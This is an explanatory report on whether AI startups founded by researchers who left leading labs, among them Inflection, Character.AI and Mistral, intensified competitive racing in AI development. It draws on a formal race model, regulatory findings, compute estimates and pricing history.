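# Inflection, Character.AI, Mistral, Reflection AI and Periodic Labs: Did AI Labs Founded by Departing Researchers Intensify the Race?

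## How can a new lab make AI development more of a race?

Researchers founded the AI companies Inflection, Character.AI, Mistral, Reflection and Periodic Labs between 2021 and 2025, mostly after leaving Google, its DeepMind lab, Meta or OpenAI. The press and investors call Reflection and Periodic neolabs, meaning research-led startups that raise money before they have a product and usually have well-known founders from a leading lab. People who worry about AI safety are interested in such companies because they suspect that each new one makes the others move faster.

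| Lab | Founded | Founders (former employers) | What it set out to build | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | 2022 | Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind, Google), Karén Simonyan (DeepMind), Reid Hoffman (LinkedIn) | A personal AI assistant | Sells AI to businesses; Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff left for Microsoft in 2024 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas (both Google) | Chatbots that play characters | Runs its chat app without its founders, whom Google rehired in 2024 |
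| Mistral AI | 2023 | Arthur Mensch (Google DeepMind), Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix (both Meta) | Language models that anyone can download | Develops and sells models from Paris |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou (both Google DeepMind) | Coding agents, later downloadable frontier models | Develops downloadable models |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | Liam Fedus (OpenAI), Ekin Dogus Cubuk (Google DeepMind) | AI that runs physical experiments to find new materials | Pursues the same aim |

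The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. Racing means that developers move faster, or take less care, because they fear a rival will get ahead. A company may also speed up because chips have become cheaper or customers are paying more, so a competitor's arrival in the same month does not show that the competitor was the cause. Evidence that a new lab intensified the race would be another developer changing a release date, a budget or a safety practice in response to it.

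### Routes to more pressure, and to less

The most obvious way a new lab can intensify the race is by competing for the lead. Once its models are close to the best, the leader could lose first place by spending a few extra months on testing, so it has a reason to skip that testing.

A lab well below the frontier can still put pressure on competitors by giving capable models away. Mistral became known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that charges for something similar must then cut its price or offer something better. This pressure is strongest on sellers of mid-range models, and it affects the frontier only if those sellers respond by building stronger models.

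New labs also compete for researchers and chips. Higher salaries and scarcer chips force all labs to raise more money, and investors who have put in more tend to want results sooner. But the same scarcity can slow the leading labs down. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a startup no longer works on OpenAI's next model, and OpenAI can't use the chips that the startup rents. Which effect is larger will vary from case to case.

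Finally, new labs add political pressure by making it harder to agree to slow down. An agreement has to bind every developer that could undermine it, so each additional capable lab is another party to persuade and monitor.

Some new labs reduce competitive pressure instead. A lab may work on a problem that the leading labs are not competing to solve, as Periodic does with materials science. Or a larger company may absorb it, often through a hire-and-license deal, in which the buyer hires the founders and staff and licenses the technology without acquiring the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection and Google with Character.AI. Such a deal removes a competitor, but it also brings talented people to a company that may already be racing.

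### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard formal treatment of the rivalry route. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

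A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is a distance Δ ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ, for an expected value of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. The two options are equally good when *s* = Δ/*e*. If *s* is any higher, the second team gains by undercutting the leader, so the leader can set *s* no higher than Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

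With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader 0.3 ahead therefore chooses safety 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. A new lab that enters 0.1 behind the leader shrinks the gap to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90%. If it enters 0.5 behind, nothing changes, because the old runner-up is still the leader's closest rival. If it leapfrogs the leader by 0.5, the risk falls to 50%, because the new leader's larger lead lets it choose more safety. Enmity matters as much as distance. If enmity is halved, the original 0.3 lead supports safety of 0.6, and the risk is 40%.

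Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. When capabilities are public, adding teams always raises the average risk. With µ and enmity both set to 1, their formula gives 67% for two teams, 83% for five and 86% for six. This is consistent with the harmless entrant above. Most newcomers to a crowded field are too far behind to affect the risk, but a few are close enough to the leader to raise the average.

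More teams also always raise the risk when nobody knows any team's capability, their own included. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can lower the risk, because weak teams gamble, strong ones do not, and the winner is less likely to be a weak one. In this case, at enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if µ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to a little over 1% if µ = 5. The case where every team's capability is public seems closer to the AI industry, which publishes benchmark scores with every release, though companies keep their strongest unreleased models to themselves.

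The model covers a single race, assumes every team has the same enmity, and omits money, prices and hiring, so it addresses only the first of the routes above. It is still useful for testing a new lab's effect by asking how close the lab came to the leader and whether anyone else was already closer.

### Who has held first place

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one measure of language-model ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

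None of the five labs is in first place at any point in that record. Inflection released its first language model in 2023 and lost Suleyman and Simonyan in March 2024, and GPT-4 had the top score for almost all of that time. Mistral's first releases also came during GPT-4's year at the top. More recently, the top score has moved between much larger companies, from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and back to OpenAI with GPT-5.2 Pro in December. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

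Those figures suggest that the gap at the top had nearly closed without help from any of the five labs. In the model, a third lab that arrives just behind two level leaders adds little, because the leaders already have almost no slack to lose. A lab entering in 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of the field, could have done more harm if it had come close enough to GPT-4.

### Anthropic as the precedent

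Commentators who discuss researchers leaving a leading lab to start their own tend to have Anthropic in mind, which became a leading lab itself. Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Lawfare, Amodei left because he feared that OpenAI did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough.

Critics in the AI safety community charge that Anthropic's founders sped up the thing they were worried about. Several of the founders had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, where Amodei had pressed for scaling those models fast. They then set up a second company that, whatever its intentions, competed on capability. These critics reject the defence that somebody else would soon have done the same, and argue that before ChatGPT not even Google was willing to spend on that scale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei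 now warns of a commercial race to the bottom while running the company that is winning the race.

Part of this charge concerns the work on GPT-3, which took place inside OpenAI and would have had the same effect if nobody had left. The narrower claim about new labs is that a second well-funded company at the frontier made the first one hurry.

Anthropic replies that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its existence "a calculated bet" on this reasoning. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that Anthropic can influence other companies through a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such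 messages, Amodei reports, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Published safety techniques and risk analyses are supposed to spread in a similar way.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues cannot settle this dispute because it assumes that every team has the same preferences, which rules out a lab that cares more about safety and pulls others along. Amodei's recruiting story is plausible but doesn't settle it either, because he has the most reason to believe it and the affected companies would need to confirm it. He concedes the critics' central point that, although the strategy works best for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". The remaining dispute is whether the safety gains outweigh the acceleration. A new lab that wants to use the same defence has to show some safety gains of its own, though a lab that never comes near the frontier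 has less acceleration to justify.

### Would an agreement to slow down cover new labs?

By 2026 many people inside the leading companies wanted a way to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The statement notes that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

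The statement sets no size threshold and does not specify which developers a pacing scheme should bind. Its phrase "frontier-wide progress" would cover a new lab with strong models but not a small lab with weak ones. Not all of its signatories come from the largest labs. The first one listed on its website is John Schulman, chief scientist of the neolab Thinking Machines, who also wants labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved. His position suggests that a neolab need not be an obstacle to an agreement.

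Amodei's November essay is more specific, proposing legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor, and limits on models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter commentary, the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a new lab would be exempt until it neared the frontier. The framework is still only a proposal, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

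Whether a law covers a startup depends largely on how it defines "near". In June, Anthropic (2026) suggested covering developers that build models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers would also have to earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that trained a model this large but stayed below both financial thresholds would be exempt.

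The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, also separates developers by size. In the text from Rep. Trahan's office, *The Frontier Act* (2026), the reviews by licensed outside assessors apply only to "very large" frontier developers.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has the opposite worry. He objected that the 10²⁵ threshold in a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in October would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He was willing to consider some of the ideas if they applied only to true frontier companies.

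Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a lab staying under that line could roughly match the frontier of eight months earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the threshold, to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out in April 2026. The model scores 149.7 on Epoch's index, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. GPT-5 took perhaps seven times as much compute, though its compute figure is speculative. GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out one day before DeepSeek's model, scores more than eleven points higher.

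If that relation held, an exempt newcomer would trail leaders who kept moving but gain on leaders who agreed to stand still, and that prospect makes them reluctant to agree. Anthropic acknowledges in its June framework that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense. Amodei's November plan moves toward such a threshold. Parekh (2026), in the second part of *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute for pacing the frontier. A capability threshold would cover a fast-rising new lab however little it had spent, provided that somebody was testing its models.

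## Did Inflection and Character.AI add pressure, before and after their founders were hired away?

Inflection had a lot of computing power for a company with so few users. In mid-2023 it raised $1.3 billion in a round led by Microsoft, according to Understanding AI's *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"*. It planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Its product, Pi, was a free chatbot meant to be a supportive companion as well as a source of information.

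### What Inflection's chips could train

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so 40% of full speed is a reasonable assumption. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), 22,000 chips would then perform 22,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The full cluster could therefore have trained a model with nearly four times GPT-4's compute in 100 days, or with the same compute in about four weeks.

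In a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems, Suleyman said Inflection's models would be 100 times larger than the current frontier models within 18 months. If "larger" means training compute, a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have taken all 22,000 chips seven and a half years, and a run ten times the size would have taken nine months. He also said that 6,000 chips were running, 1,000 to 2,000 more arrived each month, and all 22,000 would be running by December, but at that rate Inflection would have had only about 14,000 by then. Still, even 6,000 chips could have matched GPT-4's compute in a little over three months, so Inflection did have the means to train a model of that class.

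Inflection AI announced Inflection-2 in November 2023 and reported training it on 5,000 H100s with about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half of GPT-4's compute. The company reported that the model beat Google's PaLM 2 Large, which had used a similar amount of compute, on most standard benchmarks, and called Inflection-2 the second most capable language model in the world. It said that Inflection-2.5, released in March 2024, reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. The Decoder noted that Inflection needed a more complex prompting scheme to come close to GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

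Forty percent of GPT-4's compute is about a ninth of what Inflection's full planned cluster could have supplied in 100 days. Inflection never released a model on the scale that cluster allowed, so its failure is little evidence of what such a model could have done. This weakens Understanding AI's conclusion that the company's collapse is a reason to be more sceptical of scaling laws, which describe how models improve as their training compute grows.

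Taken at face value, the scores put Inflection close to the leader, but other labs were close too. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that, if Inflection's claim held up, four models had joined GPT-4's class within about a month: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5. Because Inflection was one of several labs to reach that level at about the same time, the race model implies that it added little danger, and most of its team left twelve days after the release.

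### The case that Inflection was a major lab

In August 2023, a writer in the AI safety community argued that Inflection belonged in the same group as OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, citing its compute, its funding, the quality of its first model and its plans to train frontier models. The writer added that Inflection appeared to put less effort into safety than the others, with no sizable safety team and little acknowledgement of existential risk.

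The estimate of Inflection's compute assumed that an H100 performs 10,000 teraFLOP per second, which is about ten times too high. It also wrote this figure as 10¹² FLOP per second instead of 10¹⁶, although its total for 3,600 chips, 3.6 × 10¹⁹, was based on 10¹⁶. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, 3,600 chips perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

Two other methods in the same argument gave lower figures. One used Inflection's expectation that it could train GPT-4 in four months on a cluster three times as large, which implies 6.7 × 10¹⁷. The other used a speed benchmark and a rough guess about its difficulty to reach 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The corrected chip count gives a figure between these two, while the original count gave one far above both. The writer's central estimate of 4 × 10¹⁸ was therefore about three times too high, but this error doesn't overturn the argument, since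 the planned cluster was six times the size of the existing one.

Some readers objected at the time that Suleyman's predictions were hype and that the technical report on Inflection's first model was thin. Inflection's safety record was more mixed than the criticism allowed. Suleyman had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. But neither step was a plan for dealing with models that pursue their own goals, so that part of the criticism stands.

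In April 2024 the writer withdrew the conclusion because Inflection had broken up. The writer had not accounted for the possibility that a lab with enough chips and money to compete could still lose its team within a year. Nothing in the retraction suggests that Inflection had too little compute.

### Suleyman on whether Inflection sped up the race

Suleyman's book, *The Coming Wave*, calls for containing AI through audits and choke points, and for "buying time, slowing down". Interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked how this fitted with Inflection building one of the world's largest supercomputers and planning a training run 10 or 100 times the size of GPT-4's. He also asked whether Inflection was helping to speed up the race.

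Suleyman gave three reasons why it wasn't. First, he did not think a training run of that size was dangerous in itself. He thought the danger would come from models that could act autonomously or improve themselves. Such models were about a decade away, in his view, and Inflection was working on neither capability. The nearer threat, he thought, was that powerful models would spread to people who would misuse them. Second, the incentives to build such models were overwhelming: "Me not participating certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed." Third, running a lab let him push for safety in places like the White House.

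The first reason does separate Inflection from a lab that was trying to build an autonomous general-purpose agent. It also fits Suleyman's book better than Wiblin's question implied, because a lab can train powerful models and still contain their spread by keeping them private. But it depends on having plenty of time. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Suleyman expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. Exceeding human performance is not the same as escaping human control, but this forecast leaves much less time than a decade did.

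The second reason is harder to reconcile with the book. If no developer's restraint makes a difference, every developer can use the same excuse, and only governments can slow AI development. Suleyman accepted that and called for regulation, including mandatory audits of model size. Yet he told Wiblin that he did not believe Anthropic was avoiding being the first to train at scale, and he scoffed at OpenAI's statement that it was not training GPT-5. Lab leaders who assume their rivals are pressing ahead in secret have a reason to do the same. As a remedy, Suleyman proposed that every lab disclose its compute, as he had done.

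He has stuck to part of this position. In September 2026 he called for the top labs to coordinate on safety, which according to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are.

### The Microsoft deal and Inflection's weight as a competitor

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several colleagues. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later found that Microsoft had hired almost the whole team. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) gives the terms but redacts the sums. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and a promise from Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. It also increased a line of credit to Inflection and lent back some of the hired staff for technical support during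 a transition period. Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection made no sense because it already had a chatbot and didn't need Pi's users or brand.

The CMA's inquiry is the best evidence on whether Inflection put pressure on anyone, because CMA staff read internal company documents and questioned competitors. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by UK web visits in February 2024, well behind the ninth, and its share was not growing. Several competitors knew too little about Inflection to assess it. The CMA called it "a peripheral competitor" and found no evidence that Microsoft was responding to its plans. None of the potential business customers that had looked at Inflection's models found a feature that made the models more attractive than established alternatives.

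At least one company, however, briefly regarded Inflection as a possible rival in the race itself. A few of the company's documents from late 2022 to mid-2023 mention Inflection as a potential competitor in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most things people can. Later documents tended to stress how Inflection differed. The CMA, which blacked out the company's name, reported no change of plan as a result of seeing Inflection as a potential competitor.

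The CMA was asking whether the deal would harm customers, not whether Inflection made researchers elsewhere hurry. For most competitors, it also relied on questionnaires and did not see internal files. Within those limits, the finding counts against the idea that Inflection intensified the race, because a company is unlikely to hurry rivals who barely know what it is doing.

The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 but ruled that hiring a team with its know-how can count as a merger. Jackson (2024) points out in *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger* that this opens similar deals to investigation. Such reviews would not necessarily slow the race, because competition regulators exist to keep strong rivals in the market. The CMA would have had more reason to object if Inflection had been competing more strongly with Microsoft.

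### The team at Microsoft

Microsoft gained a group that wanted to train large models at a time when its main AI products ran on OpenAI's models. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and still held the post in December 2026. Ali Farhadi leads the division's Superintelligence team, which builds Microsoft's own frontier models. Farhadi describes the long-term mission as self-sufficiency, according to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5*. In 2023, Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence. His aims and his budget appear to have grown since then.

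The clearest measure of progress is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from June 2026. Microsoft AI states in its technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, that it trained the model from scratch, without learning from the outputs of other companies' models. The model has about a trillion parameters, with about 35 billion active at a time. Microsoft trained the base model on 33.55 trillion tokens (word fragments) with about 8,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. By the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token, that took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reinforcement learning, less than Inflection reported for Inflection-2 two and a half years earlier. MAI-Thinking-1 is far more capable, so most of the gain must have come from better methods, better data and reinforcement learning.

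MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Microsoft claims it is among the strongest models of its size and competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. Two months later, Micah Hill-Smith, head of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, listed the developers whose models ranked above Google's strongest release (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). His list included Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs, but not Microsoft.

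The deal therefore ended one attempt to reach the frontier and contributed to another, at Microsoft, which had much more money. Microsoft's attempt could outlast Inflection's because it doesn't depend on investors' patience. By the summer of 2026, however, it had not produced a model close enough to the frontier to worry the leading labs. The Inflection team is also only partly responsible for Microsoft's attempt, since Microsoft had trained language models before 2024 and has since recruited elsewhere.

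### Why Character.AI's founders left Google

Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. At Google, he pushed to release a chatbot called Meena, but the company kept withholding approval. According to Huxiu's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), a Chinese profile, Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 and founded Character.AI because they were frustrated with this cautious approval process.

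Character.AI attracted many more users than Inflection did. In the CMA's data, it had between 5% and 10% of UK visits to the 14 chatbots in early 2024, behind only ChatGPT and Google's chatbot in January and February. It trained its own models, but there is little sign that they came near the frontier. Willison did not include any of them among the four models he counted as newly in GPT-4's class. When the CMA asked AI companies about the competition, they most often named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. People came to Character.AI to talk to invented characters, and a model can be good at that without leading in mathematics or programming.

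In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology, according to Quartz (2026). Shazeer, De Freitas and part of the research team joined Google DeepMind. Most accounts treat hiring them as the main purpose of the deal. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes the payment as the price of hiring Shazeer and part of the team.

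Shazeer then led Google's Gemini models with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. In June 2026 Shazeer left Google again, this time for OpenAI, where he heads architecture research.

### Did Google learn that caution costs talent?

Google held back a chatbot, lost the people who built it, and had to pay billions to get them back. If Google concluded from this that it should release products sooner, the departures made it less careful, even though Character.AI never threatened its models.

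The timing doesn't support the idea that losing Shazeer and De Freitas made Google move faster. They left in 2021, and Google still did not release a chatbot to the general public that year or the next. It declared a "code red" in late 2022, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, because it feared for its search business. ChatGPT showed that the public wanted such a product and that a competitor was ready to supply it, which would have been alarming even if nobody had left Google. The departures may instead have left Google less able to respond.

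Google's later behaviour also suggests that it did not learn a lesson from Shazeer's first departure. According to Huxiu, new conversational products still needed approval from several departments after his return, and each round of changes could take months. It gives this as a main reason for his second departure. The engineers who spoke to Nolan gave other explanations for the wave of exits in 2026: aggressive offers from competitors, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Google responded with large bonuses for some staff, which involved no change in how carefully it tests its models.

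A company that loosened its rules to keep researchers like Shazeer could lose others who want more caution. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

The $2.7 billion Google paid shows that it came to regret losing Shazeer, but there is no comparable evidence that the loss led it to change a release date or a safety practice. Its reaction to ChatGPT, by contrast, was immediate and public.

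### Did the rehiring matter more than the startup?

There is a stronger case that Character.AI's founders did more for the frontier after they returned to Google than while they were away. Shazeer was one of the three people leading Gemini. In November 2025, fifteen months after the deal, Gemini 3 overtook every competitor, and OpenAI responded by declaring a code red of its own. There is no similar evidence of a developer reacting to a model from Inflection or Character.AI when they were independent companies.

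Shazeer's share of the credit for that success is unclear. Gemini 1.5 was already comparable to GPT-4 five months before the deal, and Google had its own chips, a huge research staff and two other technical leaders. Shazeer's presence didn't guarantee success either. One engineer told Nolan that Google's problems in 2026 began in the summer of 2025, when it failed to make coding a priority, and Shazeer was still co-leading Gemini then. Former Google researcher Peter Liu saw the loss of Gemini's leadership as a serious blow, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), but a colleague's opinion doesn't show how much those leaders affected the model.

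It is still fairly safe to say that Shazeer advanced the frontier more at Google than in three years at Character.AI. Character.AI built a popular product, but its models gave leading developers little reason to worry. At Google, he worked on a model that took first place, with far more compute than a startup could afford, so even a modest contribution would have had a larger effect.

Inflection's case is weaker, because Microsoft was not a leader in training its own models and still wasn't one two years later. A hire-and-license deal speeds up frontier progress most when the buyer is already near the frontier and the person it hires can improve its main model. The deals may also encourage more departures, because founders and their investors have less to lose if they expect a large company to pay to hire the founders back should the startup struggle.

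Paying to hire researchers also does not guarantee that they will stay. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, a direct competitor, less than two years after Google hired him. Two months later Jeff Dean, another of Gemini's three leaders, announced that he was leaving Google with three colleagues to found a startup.

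## Did Mistral push other developers to move faster?

Unlike Inflection and Character.AI, Mistral kept its founders, and it gave its first models away. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found the company in Paris in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. Lample and Lacroix had led work on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The three raised €105 million within four weeks, before they had a product. Smith and Lewin (2023), in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, report that one investor backed them largely because so few people had their experience.

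Mistral's founders clearly meant to race, and they aimed in their first year to show they were one of the best teams "in the AI race". In its memo to investors, the company promised to beat ChatGPT 3.5 "by a large margin" by the end of 2023. It planned to raise another 200 million in 2024 to train models better than GPT-4, and to offer "the best technology within 4 years". It saw openness partly as a way to attract researchers and customers, and planned to keep its strongest models closed.

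### From Mistral 7B to Large 4

| Model | Released | Parameters (active per token) | Licence | Distance from the best model of its day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3 billion (all) | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use | Beat Meta's Llama 2 13B; far below GPT-4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion (12.9 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Beat GPT-3.5 on several benchmarks; well below GPT-4 |
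| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Undisclosed | Closed | Close to GPT-4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion) | Apache 2.0 | About a year and a half behind OpenAI on some benchmarks |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion (49 billion) | Open weights | Less than half of Claude Opus 5.5's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |

Mistral came closest to the frontier in early 2024 with Mistral Large, which Willison placed in GPT-4's class. It then fell behind. Its first reasoning model, released in June 2025, trailed one from DeepSeek, according to *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that labs like Mistral can catch up, but that the leaders' advantage is testing new ideas quickly, which takes a lot of computing power.

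Large 4 shows how much less of that power Mistral has. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The training run lasted about two months, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Each chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed. If the chips averaged 40% of that, the run used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which was released three and a half years earlier.

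The preview version of Large 4 scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind open models from four Chinese companies (Downing, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, 2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index, in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. The preview fell to 25, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 (Le Fil IA, *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points*, 2026). Eleven other models with published or promised weights lost a similar number of points, which suggests that the older tests had overstated their abilities. The finished version of Large 4 scores 26 (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*).

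Large 4 is more competitive at programming. It solved 41% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, about the same share as the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 solved 60.9% (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

### How Mixtral uses only part of itself

Mixtral 8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains eight blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router that picks two of them to process each token. An ordinary, or dense, language model uses all of its parameters for every token.

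Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters, rather than the 56 billion you would get from 8 × 7, because its experts share the rest of the network. Each token passes through two of the eight experts and uses 12.9 billion parameters, about 28% of the total. If the shared part has *s* billion parameters and each expert has *e* billion across all layers, then *s* + 8*e* = 46.7 and *s* + 2*e* = 12.9, so *e* ≈ 5.6 and *s* ≈ 1.6.

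Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Mixtral therefore needs about 26 billion operations per token, compared with 140 billion for Meta's dense Llama 2 70B. Mistral reported that Mixtral beat Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks.

The saving on memory is smaller. A provider has to keep all eight experts loaded, which takes 93 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than the 80 that fit on one H100. Providers serve many users at once so that each read of the parameters from memory produces many tokens. But different tokens use different experts, and with enough users the chips must read all eight. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Inference Race To The Bottom*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that serving more users at once therefore cuts costs less for Mixtral than for a dense model.

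### Did open weights force prices down?

Prices for Mixtral itself fell sharply within days. OpenAI charged $2.00 per million output tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Mistral charged $1.96 for Mixtral, which was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but cost more to run. Because anyone could download the weights, other companies could sell the same model without Mistral's permission. Patel and Nishball list the offers that followed: $1.60 from Fireworks, $0.60 from Together, $0.50 from Anyscale and $0.27 from Deepinfra, 86% below Mistral's own price. OpenRouter then offered Mixtral for free, with strict usage limits.

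Patel and Nishball calculated that every one of these providers was losing money at these prices, most of it venture capital, in the hope of winning customers. Mistral was the first company to suffer, because its rivals were undercutting it with its own model.

There are signs that the pressure reached OpenAI too. In January 2024, about six weeks after Mixtral's release, OpenAI halved the input price of GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut its output price by a quarter. But this was the model's third price cut in a year, so OpenAI was already lowering prices before Mixtral came out. By May, Mixtral was one of four models "beating down" GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to *OpenAI Is Doomed?* (Patel and Nishball, 2024). The others came from Anthropic, Meta and Databricks, and a new DeepSeek model then undercut them all.

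OpenAI cut its prices per token by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024. *Prices Tumble*, a newsletter article on the price war, attributes the general fall in prices to open models, more efficient designs and demand from AI agents. So Mistral helped bring prices down, but they would probably have fallen without it.

Mistral's effect on the frontier is more doubtful. Mixtral competed with GPT-3.5, not with GPT-4 Turbo, which cost $30 per million output tokens. Patel and Nishball expected the most capable models to earn most of the long-term profit, so falling prices in the middle of the market gave developers a reason to build more capable models, but OpenAI and Google were already doing that.

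### Did Mistral weaken the EU AI Act?

In 2023 the European Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model, a large model that others build on, to test for and reduce foreseeable risks, even if the model was open source. Mistral argued that the law should regulate products that use AI, not the models underneath. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models.

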